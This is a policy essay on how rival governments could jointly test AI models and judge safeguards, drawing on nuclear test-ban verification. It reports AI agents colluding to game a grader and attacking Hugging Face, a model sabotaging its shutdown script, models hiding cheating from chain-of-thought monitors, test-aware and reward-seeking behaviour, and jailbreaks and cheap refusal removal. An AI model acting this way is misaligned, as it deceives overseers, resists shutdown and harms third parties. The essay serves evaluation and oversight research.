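Most capability tests report a model's average score on a single try. That falls between the success rate that matters to an attacker, who may need the model to succeed only once in many tries, and the one that matters to a hospital that relies on the model and needs it to succeed every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how often AI models answer correctly at least once and how often they answer correctly every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right at least once in sixteen tries at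 a family, four for each question, and how often it would be right all sixteen times.

| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The three models' scores are close in the middle column alone. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right. Some of Opus's shortfall comes from refusing harmless questions, which counted as failures.

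To expose weaknesses, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Individual human raters answered about 91 per cent of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical rater.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 spend more effort on reasoning, its all-sixteen score rose from 35 to 68 per cent. The extra effort helped much less with pictures, which accounted for most of the wrong answers. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model honestly and report quite different reliability, which is a problem for any joint testing by governments.

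### Does the model help people do harm?

A model may contain the information needed to do something dangerous without being much use to a person who wants to do it. The person might misunderstand its advice or lack the manual skill to follow it. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can run an experiment similar to a drug trial. They recruit people with no relevant training, give half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus the model, and ask both groups to do a harmless task that needs similar skills to the dangerous one.

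Such trials have to be large. Suppose that 10 per cent of people succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it, so the model doubles the number of people who could do harm. Researchers need about 200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With 50 in each group, the chance falls below 30 per cent. A small trial that finds no clear effect is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a company that ran one could truthfully say that it found no significant increase in risk.

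Even a large trial is an imperfect measure of the real risk. Volunteers follow a protocol for a few weeks, while terrorists might spend a year, and researchers cannot ethically have volunteers make the actual weapon. The average result also may not reveal that a few participants gained a great deal, and those participants could matter most.

### Behaviour tests and models that recognise them

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In September, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a series of hacking exercises in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. The model was told only to complete each exercise. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, it went beyond the exercise in 29.2 per cent of simulations, creating fake identities and putting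 malicious code into simulated open-source projects that other people's software would depend on.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models carried out such attacks less often than GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is more informative than the 29.2 per cent figure, which depends on the scenarios AISI chose to write. The figure would have been lower if the scenarios had offered less incentive to attack.

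The number could also be wrong because the model detected that it was in a simulation. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or worse, because no real person would be harmed. Testers usually worry more about the better behaviour, because it would make a dangerous model look safe.

Training can encourage this. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to score higher. The model may learn to do what the developer wants, or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them.

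Højmark and colleagues, from the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. Their method has three steps.

1. They take two copies of the same model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learns the reverse.
2. They give both copies the same coding exercise, in which the model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.
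3. They compare how often each copy breaks the promise. If the behaviour follows the grader's supposed wishes, the model is seeking reward.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

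If a model like the late version treated a safety test as an exam in honesty, testers might see a figure close to the 9 per cent. They could reasonably conclude that the model was fairly honest, yet it might then break most of its promises in a job where it expected credit for finishing. A good result in a behaviour test is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, because models that aim to please the grader pass as well as honest ones.

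The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time. The researchers used training to instil the beliefs because models that only read about a grader's wishes sometimes treated the statement as a trap. But the o3 versions had received no safety training and OpenAI never released them, so the 87 per cent is evidence of what this kind of training can produce, not of how often a released model acts against what it said it would do. The study also covers only coding tasks.

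Published measurements of how often models notice they are being graded vary widely. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out this behaviour, the two o3 versions wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. None of these figures measures how often a given model recognises a regulator's own tests, which is what that regulator would want to know.

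### Looking inside the model

Anthropic got its 5 per cent figure by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a detector on the numbers that pass through a model as it works, and use it to find an idea that the model doesn't write down. They can then strengthen or suppress the idea and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues recount that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned lower scores in training. That experiment is better evidence than the detector alone, because a model might internally represent a task as looking like an exam without this affecting its behaviour.

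Detectors that examine a model's internal activity appeal to regulators because a model that hides its intentions in a test may not be able to hide them there. But a detector finds only what its makers trained it to find, so a clean result for grader awareness does not rule out some other hidden aim. If a detector gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary episodes, a finding of 5 per cent would be no evidence of the behaviour, so anyone who presents such a result needs to include the error rate. Outsiders can do this work only if the company gives them access to the model's files or runs the analysis for them.

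### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model goes through 300 trials without a single dangerous act. If p is the true chance of failure in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05. For small p the answer is approximately

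**p = 3/n**

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, that supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the model carried out 100 million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost a million failures daily. To support a rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Short written questions are cheap enough to run that many times, but a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

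Even these figures are too favourable, because real trials are not independent. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen tries at a family right only 70 per cent of the time, but it did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of at least one right answer by only 0.1 percentage points.

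Testers who repeat the same questions therefore learn less than they think. If the 300 clean trials consist of 50 scenarios run six times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are effectively only 50 trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to almost 6 per cent. In Kelly and colleagues' data, close variants of a question were more informative than repeats, because failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others.

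Test recognition has a similar effect. If the model recognises 240 of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60, which the testers usually won't be able to identify, show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound is about 5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the test situations are a random sample of those that will arise in use. Attackers break this assumption by choosing the situations most likely to make the model fail. Testers can do the same, which finds failures much faster than random sampling, but they then can't estimate a failure rate from the results. When a danger must be rarer than one in a million, test runs alone will seldom be enough to show that it is. This is one reason developers use safety cases, which are arguments that combine several kinds of evidence.

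### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

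OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had exercises that turned out to be impossible. Looking for a way to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. They found a general way to produce the answers within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026).

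The agents held back because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. They organised projects to deceive it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this work. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident provided evidence that no test had. Testers usually examine a model's abilities, its tendencies and the barriers around it separately, but in this case all three combined on a real company's systems. The agents also did things as a group that none could have done alone, sometimes because one risked failing its own exercise to gather information for the others. An evaluation that runs one agent at a time would never reveal this. OpenAI had reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intentions more often than its predecessor,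 but that the rate remained low. Both statements may well have been accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in the exercises, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A rule that covered only models intended for release would not have applied to that prototype.

A failure rate is much harder to get from the incident. Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would treat the agents as independent, but many joined because others had recruited them, so statistically the incident is closer to one event than to 700. The agents also knew they were being scored, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have done in ordinary work such as booking travel. The incident does undermine the assumption that a model which recognises a test will behave well in it, since these agents did real harm while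 trying to pass one.

People have to investigate an incident before they know what it is evidence of. Early on, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A company that accepted the first explanation might have hidden the solutions better without addressing the main cause.

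The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. The company set the dates they could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The team had so many long transcripts that it gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

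One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and found it surprising even after working in the field. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In August, AISI told OpenAI that models had strayed outside the permitted targets during one of AISI's own hacking tests. OpenAI's account lists 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest a model from another laboratory. AISI found these events because it reviewed what the models had done. A low incident count is reassuring only if someone has checked how thoroughly the developer looked for incidents.

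## How could rival governments come to accept the same evidence?

METR's investigators worked from transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Officials in Beijing would have little reason to trust findings reached that way, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese company's test results. Cold War governments had a similar problem with nuclear tests and partly solved it in two ways. Their scientists ran trials together for years before anyone needed the results, and in one dispute each side let the other measure its test explosions.

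### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

Seismologists from several countries met in Geneva in July 1973 to discuss how to monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is an insider's history of the group. Scientists from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both German states, India and Pakistan attended the early sessions. A Chinese expert appears in the group's official photograph of 1986.

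The group's narrow task was to design a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. No comprehensive ban existed yet, so the group's members never had to say whether anyone had broken one.

They agreed to exchange data at two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every tremor, such as when it arrived and how strong it was. Countries would send the full recordings, which were far larger, only when somebody asked about a particular event.

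In the first global trial, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly the short reports, using the weather services' telecommunications system. In the second, in 1991, they added full recordings. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. The third trial ran from January 1995 to February 2000, with a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff, and the centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events. Most of the data used for practice came from natural earthquakes, which nobody needed to keep secret.

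When the conference ordered negotiations on a test ban, it told the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the mandate reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The treaty's planned network has 321 stations, which detect tremors, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Arlington's software went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna, and many of the group's members later worked for the treaty organisation or its working groups. The scientific work continued after the treaty. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how specialists from about twenty countries met every year for five years from 1999 to calibrate the seismic network.

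Two decades of shared data did not produce political agreement. The group had shown governments what a network could detect, but some objected to the treaty for other reasons. The conference works by consensus, and talks ended in August 1996 without reaching it, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Thirty years later it had still not entered into force, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

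Daley regards the group as evidence that joint technical work can come before a political agreement, but as an imperfect model for AI because it took twenty years and operated within existing arms control institutions. Daley suggests short cycles of AI trials that participants can revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country.

### Measuring each other's bombs

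The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed the dispute over whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to in 1974. By the formulas given earlier, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan registers at about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would estimate about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

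On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Their main method was to lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the rate at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Seismologists could then check their correction for the Soviet site by comparing that figure with the tremor their own stations had recorded.

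In 1990, the year Washington withdrew its charge, the two governments completed new rules that allowed such measurements at large tests. The experiment's results were limited because one explosion calibrates only one part of one test site. The method also works only when the host announces the test and lets visitors near the hole, so it could not reveal a small secret test.

In the AI equivalent, two countries would each let the other's testers examine one model alongside the host's team. Each side would then know how its scores compare with the other's, which would help it interpret later results it could not check.

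### What the AI institutes have tried

Ten governments and regional bodies already test models together: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published results from three joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported the first, a pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

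| | Pilot, 2024 | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from others | Every member except the United States | The same nine |
| **Models** | One open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B | Two open-weight models | Two models acting as agents, and two more for hacking |
| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and evading safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information; 119 hacking tasks |
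| **Languages** | 14, in the multilingual test only | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| **Divergence** | Up to 6.5 points between institutes in mathematics and 9.4 in reading | Automated and human graders disagreed on up to 18.9% of answers (Japanese) | They disagreed on 15–41% of cases, depending on the language and the grader |

The pilot is the most worrying of the three for anyone drafting a treaty, because three friendly governments ran the same easy, public tests on the same model and got different scores.

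Institutes increasingly use one AI model to grade another, because people are slow and expensive. In both of the later exercises, the automated graders were usually more lenient than people. They often passed an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A government that relied on such a grader would tend to rate models as safer than human graders would.

The work was also unevenly divided. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the public record does not show it running any model. The record does not show Canada running one either, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, and either country may have preferred its role. Friendly governments can divide work this way, but rivals could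 not, because whoever runs the model controls the evidence. For the same reason, the seismologists were wise to have centres in both Moscow and Arlington.

### The steps of a shared test

Suppose the United States and China wanted to know whether a particular model could break into a company's network without human help. They would have to agree on seven things, nearly all of them before anyone ran the model.

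1. **The threat.** They would write down who the attacker is, what the target is and what counts as success. A model may add nothing to an intelligence service and a great deal to a criminal with $500, so teams that imagine different attackers can draw opposite conclusions from the same score. Daley also wants the funding behind each test disclosed.

2. **The protocol.** In the network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first guidance document, the institutes recommend that testers review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model. Testers should refine their instructions on 70–80 per cent of the tasks and keep the rest unseen for the final score. With 156 tasks, that would leave between 31 and 47. If a model succeeded on half of 40 final tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 15 percentage points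 either way, so a shared test would need many more tasks than the institutes have used so far.

3. **The effort.** In the pilot's reading test, the American team spent extra time improving its instructions and got a score of 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5. A government testing its own country's model has a reason to stop early. The two states could give each team the same budget of staff time, computing and tools, and count the higher score, since a test of ability gives only a lower bound. The winning team would have to repeat its result on the unseen tasks, in case it had been lucky.

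4. **The model's identity.** A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints would confirm that the tested files are the ones in use. But the same files can perform differently if the company compresses them to save money or limits how much text the model can take in. Testers therefore need to record those settings as well. After release they could put a random sample of the same tasks to the public product and compare the answers.

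5. **Replication.** A second team should repeat the test with code it has written itself, because borrowed code carries its mistakes along. In one hacking task of the third exercise, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a direct result. Seah and colleagues also give two accounts of which model did worse when its answers were made more random: their detailed analysis names one model and their key findings the other. A team with the original logs could resolve that quickly.

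6. **The uncertainty.** The American and British teams reported their reading scores with margins of 0.3 and 0.4 points, yet the scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins did not cover the differences between the teams' methods. An official who saw only "82.7, plus or minus 0.3" would have been far too confident. A joint report should give the spread between teams as well as the margin for each one.

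7. **Disagreement.** When the pilot's mathematics scores diverged, the three institutes exchanged code and logs. They found that differences in answer processing and length limits were to blame, and Singapore's corrected score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. The reading scores stayed apart because the teams had made different choices, not mistakes. Rivals could set a deadline for exchanging logs and correcting errors, then send any remaining dispute to a third team named in advance. Until that team reported, they could act on the more worrying result.

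The last step is the easiest to leave out while everyone is getting along. The American agencies that disagreed about Soviet tests in 1987 had no such rule, so the president had to decide.

The network's guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out tests of agents, of safeguards, of what models tend to do and of how much they help people cause harm. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which rivals would probably argue about most. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, have already started. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they jointly tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as registering a new employee.

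### China and the unofficial talks

China does not belong to the network and took part in none of its three exercises, but Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on a fair amount unofficially, most visibly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao endorsed red lines for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or mislead its makers about any of these abilities. In Venice that September, they called for states to fund independent research on verification.

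The scientists have agreed on roughly the first half of step one, but their statements bind no government and leave others to measure whether a system has crossed a red line. Two laboratories could both accept the red line on cyberattacks and still disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra's success on a simulated network had crossed it.

American and Chinese institutes could run a joint trial without a treaty or access to anyone's secrets. They could download the same open-weight model, run the same harmless tasks separately and exchange their scores and logs. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so the two governments would learn little about the greatest current dangers. But they would learn whether their testers get the same answers when neither side has anything to hide, and there is little point in arguing over a secret model if they don't.

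### Testing what nobody wants to share

Testers would eventually need to examine secret models and abilities. Good test questions about making a pathogen are partly a guide to making one. Publishing questions can also spoil them, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models will score higher without being more capable. A tester who knows a model well enough to judge it properly may also be able to help a competitor copy it.

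Evaluators already sort information by how sensitive it is. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, places research questions in a public tier and specific weaknesses of a model in a private one, with a middle tier for trusted networks. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute likewise recommends openness about methods, settings and uncertainty, but would withhold details that enable misuse or spoil the test. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised a public repository of "non-sensitive" findings, and each signatory can decide which findings are too sensitive to include.

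Such schemes mostly assume that the people in the trusted tier are friends. Sharing information is delicate even among friends. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. For rivals there are three main arrangements.

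| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleared panel** | Experts whom both governments have vetted see the model, the tests and the logs, and publish their findings with a margin of error | Members take what they learn home with them, and few people would be acceptable to both sides |
| **Secure test site** | One side brings the model and the other brings the test to isolated computers, and only results agreed in advance leave the building | Both sides must trust the computers, and repeated results gradually reveal more |
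| **Conclusions only** | Each state tests its own companies' models and publishes the verdict | The other side cannot check it |

Publishing only conclusions is the easiest option to arrange and the least convincing. It works best when a government reports bad news. If Beijing announced that a Chinese model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, Washington would have some reason to believe it, although a government might exaggerate to boast. Washington would learn very little from an announcement that every Chinese model was safe.

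A secure site protects both the model's files and the test questions, which makes it the most promising of the three for routine use. Its designers would have to decide carefully what information leaves the building. A single pass or fail result reveals almost nothing about how a company works, but monthly scores on 200 tasks would show a rival how fast the company was improving and at what. Daley proposes testing such systems for leaks under repeated questioning, and letting the inspected side audit what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed.

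But neither side could properly examine a surprising result if all it had was a pass or fail. Somebody would have to read the logs, as the pilot's teams did, and a cleared panel would be best used for this. Daley would let such a panel keep its methods confidential while publishing its conclusions and range of uncertainty. Limiting the panel to disputed results would also reduce how much its members learn. The arrangement still fails if the two governments cannot find a dozen experts they both trust. This is one reason to start joint trials early, while the stakes are low and the scientists can get to know one another.

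### Could the UN's panel be the assessor?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is an existing alternative, but its powers are limited. It has 40 members, including Chinese experts, and presented its first assessment in Geneva in July. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 to summarise existing research once a year, without recommending policies, and confined it to non-military matters. It has no laboratory and no right to see a company's unreleased models. An annual report could also easily miss a change as large as the one in OpenAI's models, which went from failing AISI's hardest hacking test to passing it every time within about four months.

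The UN panel is also poorly connected to negotiators. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that scientists and diplomats are working separately, and want the panel to have a formal channel into the UN's Global Dialogue before the Dialogue meets again next May. The test-ban negotiators were explicitly told to consider their experts' work, and many of those experts came from the institutions that ran the seismic stations. The UN panel's members serve as individuals, and the United States voted against their appointment.

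In its present form, the panel could not credibly rule on whether a given model is dangerous. It could do well at the more modest job of reviewing the protocol for a shared test before anyone uses it and reporting how closely different countries' results agree. That would give China a part in judging methods that the network's members have so far written without it. Washington would still have to accept the panel's opinion, and it has given no sign that it would.

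## Which AI safeguards would be adequate, and for how dangerous a model?

Even if the United States and China ran a shared test and agreed that a model could break into a company's network without help, they could still disagree about whether its developer should release it. That decision depends on how well the model's safeguards work and how much risk each government will accept. A filter that stops 99 per cent of criminal requests might be adequate for a model that helps with card fraud but far too weak for one that helps make a pathogen.

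Let *a* be the number of attempts a year that would cause a given serious harm if nothing stopped them, *s* the share that the safeguards stop, and *t* the number of such harms a year that people will tolerate. The safeguards are adequate if

**a(1 − s) ≤ t**

Safeguards are adequate if the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with them in place, is no higher than people will tolerate. If people will tolerate a particular harm once in a century, a model that would otherwise cause it once a year needs safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts. A successor that would cause it ten times a year needs safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent. If a company moved its old safeguards to the new model unchanged, they would no longer be adequate.

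### Tolerated risk in reactors and airliners

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. The average American had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody can measure that directly at a power station, so engineers use a substitute target of less than one severe core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

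A world fleet of about 440 reactors that exactly met this target would have such an accident about every 23 years. The actual record is worse, with at least five power reactors melting down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. The comparison is a little unfair because engineers designed those reactors before the American goal existed, but it is possible only because the goal is a number.

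Aviation regulators want each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, so regulators allowed one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. European guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary.

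A numerical safety target protects passengers only if engineers apply it to the right failures. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a misfire of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, so it did not class one as catastrophic. Such misfires contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

AI developers mostly avoid such numbers. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of the company's safety leaders reviews whether they do, and its top executives decide. Anthropic has come closer to a figure by proposing a bill that applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That threshold sets the size of the harm, but a regulator would also need to know what probability of it is acceptable,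 since keeping the chance of 50 deaths below 1 per cent requires very different safeguards from keeping it below one in a million.

Developers have some good reasons for leaving the number out. Aircraft makers have decades of records on how often parts fail, but nobody has such records for an attack that has never happened, and attackers adapt to whatever they find. As the calculation of clean tests showed, testing alone can seldom establish very low failure rates. These problems make *s* hard to measure, but governments can choose *t* without measuring anything, as the nuclear commission did. Companies probably also see that a published number would make it easier to prove them in breach.

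### Measures against misuse

The most common protections against misuse are training a model to refuse and running separate filters on users' requests and the model's answers. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It sent 10,000 machine-written attack prompts to a model with and without the filters. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent and raised refusals of ordinary requests by less than half a percentage point. Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations, and four of them got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions.

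The 4.4 per cent figure depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. A better measure is how long skilled people need to find a method that works across most harmful requests. In late 2025 AISI reported that this took its experts 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI also eventually found such a method for every system it tested. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop most novices but barely slow an intelligence service, so the measure is useful only alongside a description of the attacker.

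### Security of the model's files

A thief who copies a model's files can run the model without the developer's filters. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the usual scale for rating protection against theft. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should keep out. The lowest level should keep out amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days, and the middle level should keep out criminal gangs with about $1 million. The highest should withstand the most capable states' priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion. RAND judged that no company could reach the highest level soon without government help.

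AISI's Zero Energy test suggests that RAND's attacker budgets are out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network at a median cost of $168, less than a fifth of the budget RAND assumed for an amateur. The test was easier than a real theft would be, and AISI had switched off the OpenAI safeguards that normally block hacking. One company's security therefore depends partly on other companies' misuse filters. Security ratings can go out of date as AI improves, so they need expiry dates, as capability tests do.

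### Training and monitoring against misaligned behaviour

Safeguards against people don't help much when the model itself pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Developers try to train this behaviour out of the model and to catch any that remains.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this reduced covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

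A useful measure of a monitor is the share of known misbehaviour it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. OpenAI researchers measured this in 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A second model that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent of the cheating. When the monitor could also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, it caught 95 per cent. The researchers then penalised the cheating model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. A regulator given a figure like 95 per cent should therefore ask whether the developer has ever trained the model against the monitor.

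### Shutdown

A simple measure of a shutdown mechanism would be the time between the order to stop and the last copy stopping, tested in unannounced drills. Published research has mostly tested whether models interfere with shutdown. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model had access to the script, so the experiment mainly supports putting the shutdown mechanism where the model can't reach it.

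Companies can stop work when they choose to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and accepted "a real competitive cost". Stopping one's own projects is the easy case, though, because a developer can't shut down a copy of its model that has been stolen or that it has given away.

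### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. In 2023, three researchers spent under $200 to remove nearly all refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. The developer's filters don't stop such users either, because the filters run on the developer's servers and users can run the model elsewhere. For a determined user of an open-weight model, *s* is therefore close to zero for every safeguard the user can remove, and testers should measure the model's danger without those safeguards.

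Some protection can survive further training if a model never learned the dangerous knowledge in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes small models trained on text that the researchers had filtered to remove material on dangerous biology. The models performed normally on other subjects, and they still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on as much as 300 million tokens of such material. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in their input. The method is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

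Since developers cannot recall an open-weight model, a sensible rule would require a wider margin before release and an estimate of what users could do with the model after a year or two of better tools. The burden would fall mostly on countries without frontier developers, which rely on open models to avoid depending on an American or Chinese company. A government that values this independence could reasonably set a higher *t* for open models, provided it takes into account that people in other countries share the risk.

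### Tying safeguards to thresholds

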